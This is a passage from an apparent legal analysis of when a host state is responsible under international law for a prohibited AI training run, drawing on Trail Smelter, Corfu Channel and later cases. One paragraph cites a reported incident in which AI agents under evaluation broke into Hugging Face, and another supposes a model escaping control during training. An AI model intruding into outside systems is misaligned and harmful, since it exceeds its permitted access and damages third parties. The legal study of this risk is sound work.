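| H receives a credible warning on day 20 and ignores it, and the run finishes | No breach, unless a court implies a duty to police firms | Breach | Breach from day 58 |
| H has a sound law and competent inspectors, but the firm deceives them with five shell companies | No breach | Probably no breach | Breach from day 58 |
| H's inspectors discover the run on day 60 and stop it at once | No breach | Probably no breach | Breach from day 58 to day 60 |
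| H has no law on data centers, and a hardware fault ends the run on day 40 | No breach | Breach | No breach |

The ban requires almost nothing of H, so it is easy to sign but nearly useless against a firm that rents chips abroad. The guarantee is simple to apply, since nobody has to examine H's inspection budget or find out what its officials knew. It also gives H the strongest reason to keep prohibited training out. However, it treats a careful host that was deceived the same as one that ignored a warning, and it does not cover a host that had no law against the training when only a broken machine prevented it.

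The guarantee could also discourage reporting. A host that discovers the run on day 60 and tells the other parties has admitted a breach, so its officials may prefer to stop the run without reporting it or the copy the firm may already have made. Under the duty to take measures, a prompt report is evidence that H was diligent. This seems a serious disadvantage of the guarantee, because one of the agreement's main purposes would be to find out about such runs quickly.

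The five shell companies raise a problem of definition under any of the clauses. Each performs only about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit, so H could say that it hosted five lawful runs. The agreement would need to treat linked orders for the same model as one run. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to hardware, counting chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

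The best clause would probably start from a duty to take measures and add a few fixed obligations, as the seabed rules do. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a suitable addition in its instruction to report and halt a run on discovery. H would then have an excuse if the firm had fooled competent inspectors, but not if H knew about the run and let it continue. Small states could accept such a clause more easily than a guarantee, which would expose them to the kind of open-ended risk that worried Nauru.

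## Whether a training run counts as harm to other states

A claim under the no-harm rule depends on the danger a training run poses to other states, not on the number of operations it uses. Lawyers usually start from the Trail Smelter arbitration, a case about sulphur fumes, to decide what counts as harm.

### The smelter at Trail

A private Canadian company smelted zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. In 1930 it was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day. The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees there. A farmer made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that it was doing damage, and paid some landowners, but these private settlements stopped in 1928. By then the American government had taken up the matter with Canada.

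A joint commission of the two countries put the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay that sum. It also agreed to let three arbitrators decide on any later damage and on how the smelter should operate, and to carry out their decision. The arbitrators gave a first decision in 1938 and a final one in 1941, and both are in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941).

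Canada's consent limits what we can conclude from the case. McIntyre pointed out in *The current state of development of the no significant harm principle* (2020) that the two governments had already settled the question of Canada's responsibility, so the tribunal had little need to examine which precautions Canada was obliged to take. H, by contrast, would probably contest its responsibility from the start.

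In 1938 the tribunal awarded $62,000 for damage to cleared land and $16,000 for damage to timber. It refused compensation for livestock and for property in the nearest town because the United States had not proved that the fumes damaged them. It also refused compensation for local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because it considered this loss too indirect, remote and uncertain. The United States also claimed compensation for the violation of its sovereignty, but the only loss it listed was the cost of investigating the fumes, which the tribunal held the convention did not cover.

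In their 1941 decision, the arbitrators concluded that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air or water pollution, so they relied on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. They held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran it.

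The tribunal then told the smelter how to operate. The smelter could release between zero and 11 tons of sulphur an hour, depending on the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. A recorder stood six miles downriver. If it measured 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavorable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour or, in bad turbulence, stop them. The smelter had to send monthly summaries to both governments, whose investigators could inspect the plant. The tribunal also provided for compensation if the fumes did damage, even if the smelter had followed every rule.

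The United States had asked for a simpler rule that would require a fixed payment whenever the sulphur dioxide exceeded a set concentration for a set time. The tribunal refused because this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily. It was willing to use meter readings to regulate the smelter, but not to require payment on the basis of a reading alone. A compute limit resembles the American proposal because exceeding it has consequences even without proof of damage. States can agree to such a limit, but *Trail Smelter* does not support the view that general international law already contains one.

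### Why a training run fits badly

The fumes from the Trail smelter did damage on arrival, whereas a finished model injures nobody when the firm copies it from H to servers in D. Harm occurs only if somebody then misuses the model or it does something its makers did not intend. If an attacker used the model to disable a foreign hospital system a year later, the consequence would be serious, but the victim state would have to trace the failure back through the attacker, and anyone who had passed on a copy, to a particular training run in H.

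On day 90, before anyone has used the model, the only harm a worried state can show may be the cost of strengthening its own defenses. The nearest equivalent in *Trail Smelter* is the cost of the American investigation, which the tribunal refused to award, although it based that refusal on the convention's wording.

Some of the cases the arbitrators cited are more useful to a complaining state than the rule they drew from them. In one, the Swiss canton of Solothurn objected to a shooting range in the canton of Aargau that endangered its territory. The Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting because of the danger. It later let the range reopen with improvements, because Solothurn's demand that the danger be removed completely went too far. For H, a similar approach would mean making the firm take precautions, but not necessarily refusing the run.

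Another of the cases favors H. The phrase "clear and convincing evidence" comes from a suit in which New York tried to stop New Jersey from discharging sewage into New York Bay. Equally reliable experts disagreed about whether the water would be clean enough, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene. Experts disagree at least as much about advanced AI, so a tribunal that followed this case would probably dismiss a complaint based on general warnings.

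### The requirement of physical consequences

In 2001 the International Law Commission also completed articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, separate from the Articles on State Responsibility. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), written by the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, recalls that the General Assembly took note of them. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them, so they bind H only where they reflect customary international law.

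Article 1 covers activities that international law does not prohibit but that involve a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". Article 2 defines that risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Transboundary harm is harm to persons, property or the environment in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control, whether or not the two states share a border. The Commission explained that "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, which seems to be a lower threshold than the one in *Trail Smelter*.

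Most of this fits the worked case. A training run in H can endanger a state on another continent, and even a small chance of disaster counts as a risk. Article 1 also requires the activity to be lawful, which the run is if neither H nor D has joined the AI agreement.

The phrase "physical consequences" makes it hard to count a training run as harm to other states. The Commission wanted to leave out harm from monetary and social policies, so it required that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm result from that quality. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion, because the stored materials are explosive, but not the risk of war, because stockpiling weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in one.

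Criminals who use the model against a hospital are like soldiers who take weapons from the stockpile. A model that got out of control during training and disrupted computers abroad would be more like the explosion. Even then, the software would cause the damage, and H could argue that software has no physical quality in the relevant sense. Other states could reply that a hospital whose machines have stopped has suffered a physical consequence. That reply would be less convincing if the model had only copied a foreign company's files.

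However, the Commission adopted the physical requirement to keep its project manageable, not because it had found the same limit in customary law. The customary no-harm rule may therefore be broader than the 2001 articles, as Coco and de Souza Dias believe.

### Risk and damage in the climate opinion

The International Court of Justice relaxed some of these conditions in its 2025 climate opinion. It cited *Trail Smelter* as the first recognition of a duty to prevent transboundary environmental harm, and held that the duty also applies to global environmental concerns, including the climate. Some states had argued that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, such as fumes blowing onto a neighbor's farm.

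In paragraph 275, the Court explained that a risk of significant harm depends on both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state owes. States must also consider the long-term risks that present activities may pose. If this reasoning applied to AI, H would have to look beyond the 90 days of the run and consider what people might do with the finished model and what the model might do by itself.

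Paragraph 276 concerns cumulative effects. The Court held that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of several states, and of private actors under their jurisdiction, even if it is difficult to identify each state's share. States must therefore assess how the activities they host may add to others. Suppose that 20 states each host one very large training run, and that each run independently has a 1% chance of ending in disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

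1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

A government that considered only its own data center would greatly underestimate the problem it was helping to create. But the comparison with climate change is imperfect, because greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere and do their damage together, while in this example a single model could cause the whole disaster and the other 19 hosts would have contributed nothing to it.

In the holding most important for H, the Court said that a state is responsible if it commits a wrongful act, whether or not the act causes harm (para. 433). Causation matters when another state claims reparation, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury. The Court refused to presume such a link. A complaining state might therefore obtain a finding that H had failed to regulate the firm, but no compensation.

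Brunnée considered this a crucial clarification. The Court's judgments in *Pulp Mills* and in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua had seemed to suggest that a state breaches the duty of prevention only if harm occurs. Brunnée thinks the 2025 opinion supports the view that even failing to assess a risk could be a breach.

H would probably fail if it argued that a state is responsible only once harm occurs. It could cite paragraph 429, where the Court described the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations. It could add that the General Assembly had asked about states that had already caused such harm, so the Court did not need to decide what happens when a risk never materializes. But paragraph 433 is much more explicit on this point, and it agrees with the International Law Commission's position that responsibility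 does not generally require damage.

### Extending the duty beyond the environment

The climate opinion describes a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and a trained model is not pollution. Anyone who applies the opinion to AI therefore has to show that the environmental duty is one example of a wider duty.

The cases support this well. The Court traced the environmental duty back to *Corfu Channel*. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators relied on a general duty to protect other states against injurious acts by private persons, and cited the *Alabama* and the Swiss shooting range. If the principle covers warships, mines, bullets and fumes, H needs to explain why it should not also cover software.

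H's best reason is that a general duty does not determine what counts as an injury. The arbitrators thought this was the real difficulty, since Canada had not disputed the duty itself. In the climate proceedings, the Court could use reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to identify the harm as rising seas, extreme weather and damage to ecosystems, but nobody can give a court an equally settled account of what a particular AI model will do.

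The wider duty could also cover too much. If a training run counted as harmful simply because somebody might misuse the result, it would be hard to exclude encryption software and university chemistry courses, which give people abilities that some of them will misuse abroad. Few governments think they injure other states by allowing either. A court could exclude them by requiring a risk of very severe harm, but it would then have to estimate that risk, which experts disagree about.

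The case for extending the duty is stronger when an AI system itself does the damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation with the evaluation organization METR into a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI system can therefore harm outsiders before a company releases it as a product. If the firm's unfinished model attacked a foreign hospital from the chips in H, the damage would come from H's territory, much as the fumes came from Trail.

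This would give H a reason to ask whether the firm had isolated the model from outside networks, and would give other states a reason to complain if H never asked. It would not make every large run harmful.

### Limits on a technology before it does damage

Solar geoengineering raises a similar problem. It would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles that aircraft spray into the stratosphere. Some methods appear technically feasible, but nobody has deployed them. Side effects could include disrupted monsoons and damage to the ozone layer, and they would reach countries that never agreed to the project.

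Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argued that the duty of prevention already restricts states before any damage occurs, even without a geoengineering treaty. How much it restricts them depends on which of three readings one accepts:

- **A ban:** States may not develop the technology if it is incompatible with the duty of prevention. At a minimum, they may not deploy it while transboundary harm remains possible.
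- **Safeguards:** States may develop it if they meet conditions such as caution, openness and a prior assessment of its effects.
- **Side effects only:** States may go ahead as long as they take some steps to reduce the harm and deal with whatever harm follows.

Sulyok compared the ban with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI because their risks are unacceptable, and the safeguards with the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Sulyok rejected the reading that the duty of prevention covers only side effects, because the duty concerns the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened. But as of May 2025, no court had found a breach of the duty without material harm. The climate opinion two months later supported Sulyok's argument in principle, although the Court did not find any state in breach.

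Under the ban, H might have to refuse almost any very large training run, since nobody can prove that a new model will never cause harm abroad. The duty to apply safeguards fits the case law better. It is close to what the Swiss court required of the shooting range and to the risk assessment that is part of due diligence.

The comparison with geoengineering also shows a weakness in the case against H. Spraying particles changes an atmosphere that all states share, while a training run is closer to designing the aircraft that sprays them. Sulyok left open whether research requires as much care as deployment, and H could argue that training is only research. Other states could reply that the difference matters less for AI because a finished model is easy to copy. Once the firm has moved the file abroad, H can no longer influence how anyone uses it, so the data center may be the last place where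 H can prevent harm.

Sulyok also argued that states cannot use a treaty to escape the duty they owe to states outside it. A state that never joined the AI agreement could therefore still complain about a dangerous run that the agreement permits. Complying with the agreement would help H show that it had been careful, but would not be conclusive.

### When the breach occurs

Even if the no-harm rule covers AI, a court would have to determine when H broke it. Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when that event occurs. For H, the event could be the training run or the damage the model later does.

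If H has joined an agreement that requires it to prevent runs above the limit, the event it must prevent is the run itself, and H is in breach from day 58 to day 90 if it was careless. The model that remains afterward is a lasting effect of the run and does not prolong the breach, unless the agreement also forbids keeping such a model.

Under the customary no-harm rule, H would be in breach only when damage occurs abroad, because the run injures nobody by passing 10²⁶ operations. If criminals used the model to shut down a foreign hospital system 14 months after the run, H would first be in breach then, long after it had lost any chance to stop the firm. The International Court of Justice has similarly held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs.

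Alternatively, the no-harm rule may require H to take reasonable measures against a risk rather than prevent a particular event. Article 14(3) would then not apply, and H would be in breach once a careful government would have acted, perhaps a few days after the letter arrived. Kreuzer's account of the rule, Brunnée's reading of the climate opinion, and paragraph 433 of that opinion support this interpretation. However, the Court left the time of breach to individual cases in paragraph 423, although some states had asked it to treat climate breaches as continuing or composite acts.

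The three possible duties produce different results if H ignores the letter:

| H's duty | Criminals use the model 14 months after the run | The model never harms anyone | A hardware fault ends the run on day 40, and no harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent runs above the limit, under an AI agreement | Breach from day 58 to day 90 | Breach from day 58 to day 90 | No breach |
| Prevent significant harm abroad | Breach when the attack occurs | No breach | No breach |
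| Take reasonable measures against a risk of significant harm | Breach from soon after day 20 | Breach from soon after day 20 | Breach from soon after day 20 |

The results in the last row assume that the letter contained good evidence of danger, because H would have no duty to act against a run that posed no significant risk. On that assumption, a duty to take reasonable measures is the most convincing version of the no-harm rule. H can take or neglect those measures only while it has some control over the run, and other states need to be able to complain while the run is still under way.

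The choice of event also matters if H leaves the agreement. If the agreement required H to prevent damage from prohibited training, and H withdrew six months after the run, H could argue that the agreement no longer bound it when the hospital attack came eight months later. Negotiators can avoid this by requiring hosts to prevent the run itself.

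## How much a host state must know

A government that has received a detailed warning letter cannot claim that it never heard of the training run. Most hosts would get no such letter, because the firm has strong reasons to hide a prohibited run and the run does no damage abroad that would alert anyone. H's responsibility may then depend on whether the law requires actual knowledge, meaning that a complaining state must show that H's officials knew of the run, or only constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats H as knowing what its officials should have known.

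### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The leading case concerns a strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The British navy swept a channel through it in October 1944, found no mines, and checked it again in early 1945. On October 22, 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers were sailing north through this channel when the destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine off the Albanian coast. The other destroyer, the *Volage*, hit a second mine while towing the *Saumarez*. By the British government's count, the explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same channel.

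Britain accused Albania of laying the mines itself, or of conniving with Yugoslavia to have them laid. It offered no evidence for the first accusation, and Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. To prove connivance, Britain relied mainly on a former Yugoslav naval officer, who testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The International Court of Justice held that this did not prove where the mines had ended up. It required more certainty for "a charge of such exceptional gravity", and it never established who had laid them.

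Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The Court eventually accepted this, but it refused to presume knowledge from territorial control alone. The minefield's presence in Albanian waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew or ought to have known of it, or shift the burden of proof to Albania. The Court added that a state in this position may have to give an explanation. It cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and up to a point it may have to say how it used the means it had to find out.

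The Court then allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because Albania's exclusive control of its territory made it hard for anyone else to investigate there. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behavior. It had watched the strait closely since May 1946 and had fired toward British cruisers. Lookout posts were under orders to report every movement to a coastal commander. After the British sweep in November, Albania complained to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about the mines, although anyone who had laid them without its consent had seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece immediately set up a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania opened no inquiry. The Court thought this behavior was hard to reconcile with ignorance but would make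 sense if Albania had known about the mines and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

The other evidence concerned what the lookouts could see or hear. The nearest mine was 500 meters from the shore, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. In January 1949, two of the experts went to Albania and watched a test on a moonless night with a blacked-out motor ship that sat very low in the water. From a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post, observers could hear the ship at 1,800 meters and see it at up to about 1,900. The experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal lookout must have noticed the minelaying. According to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, the judges held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

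Some governments, including Austria and Costa Rica, rely partly on this case for a duty that covers constructive knowledge (what a state should have known, even if it didn't), but that goes further than the judgment. The Court found from indirect evidence that Albania actually knew about the minefield, because nobody could have laid it without the government's knowledge. It did not hold Albania responsible for failing to keep a better watch. The Court did mention what a state "ought to have known", so it might have accepted constructive knowledge on other facts, but it did not need to decide.

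### The warning Albania owed

Albania's lawyers conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn the ships. The Court reasoned that even if the minelayers had come only the night before, when it might have been too late to notify all shipping, Albania could still have warned the British squadron. A lookout post reported the squadron at about 1 p.m., almost two hours before the first explosion, and Albania did nothing to warn it.

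What H must do depends on when it finds out. If H learns of the run on day 89, it has no time for a full investigation, but it may still be able to have the chips switched off. If it learns on day 91, it can no longer prevent the run, but it could still have a duty to tell other states that the model exists if the agreement requires this or the model is dangerous enough.

Britain first claimed £875,000 and later reduced this to £843,947. The International Court of Justice (1949) recorded the final claim as £700,087 for the *Saumarez*, £93,812 for the *Volage* and £50,048 for the deaths and injuries. Albania did not attend the compensation hearing. The Court awarded the final claim in full in December 1949, according to Britain's parliamentary record (Hansard, 1950).

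### The embassy in Tehran

Knowledge was much easier to prove in the Tehran hostages case, because the victims had called for help. On November 4, 1979, militants overran the American embassy over about three hours, and no Iranian police or soldiers tried to stop them. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice found too little evidence that the militants had acted for the Iranian state when they attacked, but it held Iran responsible for its own inaction. The authorities were "fully aware" of their duty to protect the embassy and, because of the appeals for help, of the urgent need to act, and they had the means to do so.

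The Court relied on what Iran had done on other occasions. When armed attackers seized the same embassy in February 1979, Revolutionary Guards arrived promptly and freed the ambassador. Three days before the November attack, the police protected the embassy from a large crowd. Militants who invaded an Iraqi consulate on November 6 soon had to leave. The Court concluded that Iran's failure to protect the embassy on November 4 was due to more than negligence or a lack of means.

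A letter to H on day 20 is similar to the embassy's calls for help, though less urgent. H's record would matter too. If H had, the year before, stopped another firm's training run at the same data center within two days, it could hardly argue that its officials did not understand the letter or had no power to act on it. But the case does not establish the minimum a state must know, because Iran knew everything it needed to and the Court did not have to consider whether less would have been enough.

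After the attack, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, approved the occupation and decreed that it would continue, and the Court then treated the militants as agents of the state. H could face a similar argument if its government learned of the run and officially adopted it as policy. Welcoming the rental income would probably not be enough, since the Court did not think that later congratulations had made the attack an act of Iran.

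### A serious risk of genocide

The International Court of Justice (2007) judged a government whose information was less complete. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered the men of the Muslim community in Srebrenica. The Court found that the killings were genocide but that Serbia had not committed them. It then considered whether Serbia had been complicit in the genocide or had failed to prevent it, and applied a different standard of knowledge to each question.

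For complicity, the authorities in Belgrade had to be fully aware that the Bosnian Serb forces would use their help to commit genocide. Belgrade had given those forces substantial military and financial aid. But the decision to kill the men came shortly before the killings, most of which took place between July 13 and 16. The complicity claim failed because Bosnia had not conclusively shown that anyone had told Belgrade of that decision.

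A state can breach the duty to prevent genocide with much less knowledge. In paragraphs 431 and 432, the Court held that the duty to act begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will occur. According to the Court's summary, the Belgrade authorities "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk" once the Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica. They knew how deeply the two communities hated each other and had information expressing serious concern. Serbia could not show that it had done anything to avert the killings, and the Court found it in breach.

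This standard is very useful to a state complaining about H. The training run stays below the limit until day 58, so before then nobody can know for certain that the run will exceed it. If H had to be certain, its duty to prevent the run would begin only after the run had exceeded the limit. The Court rejected this kind of reasoning for genocide, because a duty to prevent something is pointless if it begins only once the thing is happening.

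The Court also held that a state cannot excuse its inaction by proving that its efforts would have failed. One reason was that several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. H would therefore have a poor defense in arguing that the firm would have moved the run to another country.

Still, the Court limited its reasoning to the Genocide Convention. Serbia's situation was also unusual, because two court orders in 1993 had already placed specific obligations on it. One required it to ensure that armed groups under its influence did not commit genocide. H would have no such order alerting it to the risk. A court might also be slower to decide what a government should have known about a breach of a compute limit than about a massacre. But the 2007 judgment is better authority for constructive knowledge than *Corfu Channel*, because the Court stated the standard expressly.

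### What governments accept for hacking

Jensen helped write the Tallinn Manual, and his article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018) reports that the manual's experts agreed that constructive knowledge is enough for cyber operations. In their view, a state must act if it knows that someone is using its territory for a harmful operation, or if it objectively should have known in the normal course of events. It does not have to monitor its networks to find out.

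In statements collected by CCDCOE, the African Union, Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland also accept some form of constructive knowledge. Norway says, for example, that a state is more likely to be in breach for missing an attack that used well-known, easily detected malware than one that used sophisticated new malware. Sweden accepts the standard "in principle", but would consider how hard it is to discover what private hackers are doing.

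The African Union's statement is less clear. One paragraph refers to acts that a state "knows or should have known" about, but in the next, the duty arises only if the state "has knowledge". The statement leaves the question to be decided case by case, based on the information, technical capabilities and money available to the state. A small host with no specialists could use this to argue that it could not realistically have recognized a training run.

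New Zealand disagrees with the majority and thinks any binding duty should require actual knowledge. Ireland says constructive knowledge can be enough if it "can be ascertained to an appropriate level", but acknowledges that states do not agree on when it is enough or what standard to apply. Singapore lists the required degree of knowledge among the questions states still need to discuss.

According to UNIDIR, a group of UN experts in 2021 interpreted the voluntary norm on the use of territory as applying when a state "is aware or has been notified in good faith" of a wrongful act. They did not expressly include acts the state should have known about. They also did not require the state to discover everything itself, since another government can notify it. The experts added that the norm does not require a state to monitor all activity on its networks.

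The United States rejects the general duty, but its 2021 statement added that a state "must take reasonable steps" once someone notifies it of harmful activity from its territory. This is hard to reconcile with having no legal duty, although the United States may have meant the requirement as policy. Japan presumes that, at a minimum, a state has a duty when it receives a credible notification about a group on its territory that the state supports, financially or otherwise. H may have granted the data center a tax break, but this probably would not make the foreign firm a group that H supports.

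The International Law Commission may eventually clarify how much a host state must know. In the July 2026 debate, Oyarzábal asked it for a "more robust analysis" of the phrase "ought to have known". He thought due diligence had long required a state to show the vigilance of a good government as well as respond to actual notice, and that a state should know more as technology improves. If he is right, H's duty to be informed would grow as tools for recognizing large training runs improved.

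Legal authorities currently favor a constructive knowledge standard, at least where a duty to prevent exists. They do not settle how much information a state must actively collect, a question that matters more for AI training than for hacking.

Jensen pointed out a weakness in these rules even for hacking. If terrorists in one country attack another through computers in a third, the countries involved will probably learn of the attack only after the victim has suffered enough damage to trace it. The victim then has to wait while the other two check its evidence and decide what they can feasibly do. With AI training, there may be no damage to trace, so another government would have to learn of the run from an informant, intelligence or perhaps records of chip sales. A rule that depended entirely on notice would therefore miss many prohibited runs.

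### The run, its size and its illegality

If H has joined the AI agreement, its officials must know, or have reason to know, that the training run is likely to exceed 10²⁶ operations. It is not enough for them to know that a foreign firm is renting chips, or even that the firm is training a model.

Officials do not need an exact figure. Fifty thousand chips running at full speed for 90 days would perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, so the run exceeds the limit if the chips average more than about 26% of their maximum speed. The worked case assumes 40%, which puts the run over the limit on day 58. An official who knows the number of chips, the rental period and that the customer is training one model can see long before then that a breach is likely.

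H does not need to know who is behind the run. The Court held Albania responsible without finding out who had laid the mines. H might need the firm's real identity to prosecute the right person, but it could stop the chips without it.

Whether H must know that the run is illegal depends partly on which states have joined the agreement. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court asked whether Albania knew of the mines, not whether its officials understood the law on warning ships. In the Tehran case, it found that Iran was aware of its obligations but did not suggest that ignorance would have excused it. If H has signed the agreement, it can be expected to know its terms, and a mistaken legal opinion from one of its ministries would be a weak excuse.

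If only D has joined the agreement, H needs more facts to know that the run violates anyone's rights. The firm's managers may be in D while its contract names a subsidiary elsewhere, and H may not know that D's government ordered the run. A notice could supply these facts. Without one, it would be hard to argue that H should have known them, because a state outside the agreement has no particular reason to check its data center customers against other countries' treaty obligations.

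If neither state has joined, H must know about the danger, and the size of the training run matters only as evidence of that danger. The "plausible indications" test helps determine how much evidence of danger a state needs, but H would still have to know about the particular activity.

### From a power bill to a confirmed run

Suppose D and H have both joined the agreement. The table applies three standards to four situations, and H has more information in each situation than in the one before. The standard in the last column comes from the UN experts' voluntary norm.

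| What H has | Actual knowledge | Should have known | Aware or notified in good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sees only that the data center uses a great deal of electricity | No | Probably not | No |
| It holds customer records that nobody has read | Probably not | Yes, if the records point clearly to a very large run | Probably not |
| Another state sends a notice | Of the allegation, but not yet of the run | Yes, if a reasonable check would confirm it | Yes, if the notice is sincere |
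| Its own regulator confirms the run | Yes | Yes | Yes |

High power demand shows that the data center is busy, but not what its customers are doing. Many businesses rent large numbers of chips for lawful work. Holding H responsible on this evidence would come close to presuming knowledge from control of territory, which the Court refused to do. The power use could still be a reason for H to question the operator, especially if H has promised the other parties that it will look out for large training runs. If H asked and received a plausible answer, it would be in a strong position.

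**Unread records.** The clearest case for constructive knowledge is a report that the state has received but not read. Suppose H's licensing office requires data centers to report their largest customers, and one report, unopened in an inbox, lists a single customer with 50,000 chips for 90 days, "for training a language model". No official actually knows of the run, but any competent official who opened the report would see the problem, and a licensing office can reasonably be expected to read the reports it requires.

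The result would probably be different if the firm used five shell companies. Each would appear to rent 10,000 chips, which could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so each report would look lawful by itself. H should have recognized the run only if something connected the orders, such as the same bank account, the same start date and a request to link all the chips together. A court would have to ask whether a normal review would have caught the connection, much as Norway distinguishes between familiar and novel malware.

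If another government sends the host state a letter naming the firm, the address and the number of chips, the host state can check within days. A letter stating only that "prohibited training may be taking place in your country" gives it little to check. The host state does not have to believe either letter, and a rival government might send false ones to harass a successful data center industry. But the host state cannot dismiss a specific and credible letter without looking into it. Austria's position gives the example of a state that breaches its duty by rejecting a victim's notice about hackers on its territory and refusing to investigate.

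Once H has had enough time for a reasonable check, a court could treat it as knowing what that check would have revealed. If H did check, but the firm fooled competent inspectors with forged records, H would have a good argument that it neither knew nor should have known. The complaining state still has to prove that a prohibited run took place, because the notice alone doesn't establish that.

**Confirmation.** Once H's regulator has confirmed the run and its size, H has actual knowledge on every standard. It should not matter if the regulator failed to tell a minister. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court inferred what the Albanian government knew from what coastguards would have seen, and H's regulator is also part of the state. H would likely have the full awareness that complicity requires only at this stage, and then only for help it gave after finding out.

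The "reasonable ground to believe" standard in the 1871 rules applied to the *Alabama* would probably lead to much the same results as the "should have known" column. If the duty to stop a run required actual knowledge, it would often begin too late, because a government may need weeks to confirm what a customer is doing. A better rule for preventing prohibited training would require the state to investigate when there is a serious warning sign, and to stop the run once the investigation has confirmed, or should have confirmed, that the run is likely to exceed the limit.

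### The advantage of not looking

A knowledge requirement can give governments a reason to stay ignorant. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania lost partly because it had watched the strait so carefully. With no lookout posts and no orders to report every ship, it would have had a better chance of convincing the Court that it had missed the minelayers. A government that wants income from data centers might conclude that it is safest to employ no inspectors, require no reports and never ask what the chips are for.

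The incentive not to monitor is strongest if only actual knowledge counts. Counting constructive knowledge does not remove it, because what a state should know "in the normal course of events" depends on what it normally does. If H collects no records, there are none it should have read. Canada's position, reproduced by CCDCOE, also leaves some room for this problem. Canada would probably not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to an activity it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state became aware of it.

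Coco and de Souza Dias give the usual answer, which is that every state must have a minimum of government machinery. Austria also requires this for cyber activities, and compares a state's conduct with that of an average "good government". Coco and de Souza Dias describe the duty in cyberspace as covering harms that are "known or foreseeable", so a state could not escape responsibility merely because nobody had told it about the harm. If H had set up no such machinery, its ignorance would be evidence that it had been careless.

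Opponents reply that a duty to look can quickly become a duty to monitor everyone. In statements on hacking, Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway all reject a general duty to monitor activity on their networks. Monitoring is expensive, and a government that reads private communications to look for hackers also learns a lot about everyone else. Austria added that states may not use due diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights. A data center's other customers might include hospitals, banks and competing AI companies, which would all have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their data.

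This reply is persuasive for ordinary internet traffic, because someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, and a government that wanted to catch every attack would have to watch almost every computer. It is less persuasive for a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, which needs a very large number of chips for weeks. H could learn of orders for 50,000 chips without reading any customer's files, and a country may have only a few data centers that can fill such an order. The governments that refused to monitor *all* cyber activity were not thinking about the much narrower task of tracking orders this large.

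Two of them also left room for an intermediate duty. Costa Rica expects states to exercise "a reasonable degree of vigilance" over their networks even without general monitoring. Ireland would require a state to take preventive steps when it is aware of an identifiable risk that someone intends to carry out a harmful operation. H could do something similar by paying attention to very large orders and looking more closely only when something seemed wrong.

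If the host state has joined the agreement, a court could reasonably hold that it should know about the largest computing orders on its territory, because it cannot apply the limit it accepted without knowing about them. The argument is much weaker if the state has not joined, because it would have to pay for checks to enforce a limit it never accepted. States outside the agreement would therefore still benefit most from not checking.

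The drafters could avoid most of this problem for the parties by making record-keeping a separate obligation. A host that collected no records would then gain nothing by arguing that it knew too little.

### Proving what the host knew

The complaining state must prove that the run took place and that H knew or should have known of it. Under *Corfu Channel*, the data center's location on H's territory does not shift the burden of proof to H, although H may have to explain what it did to find out about the run.

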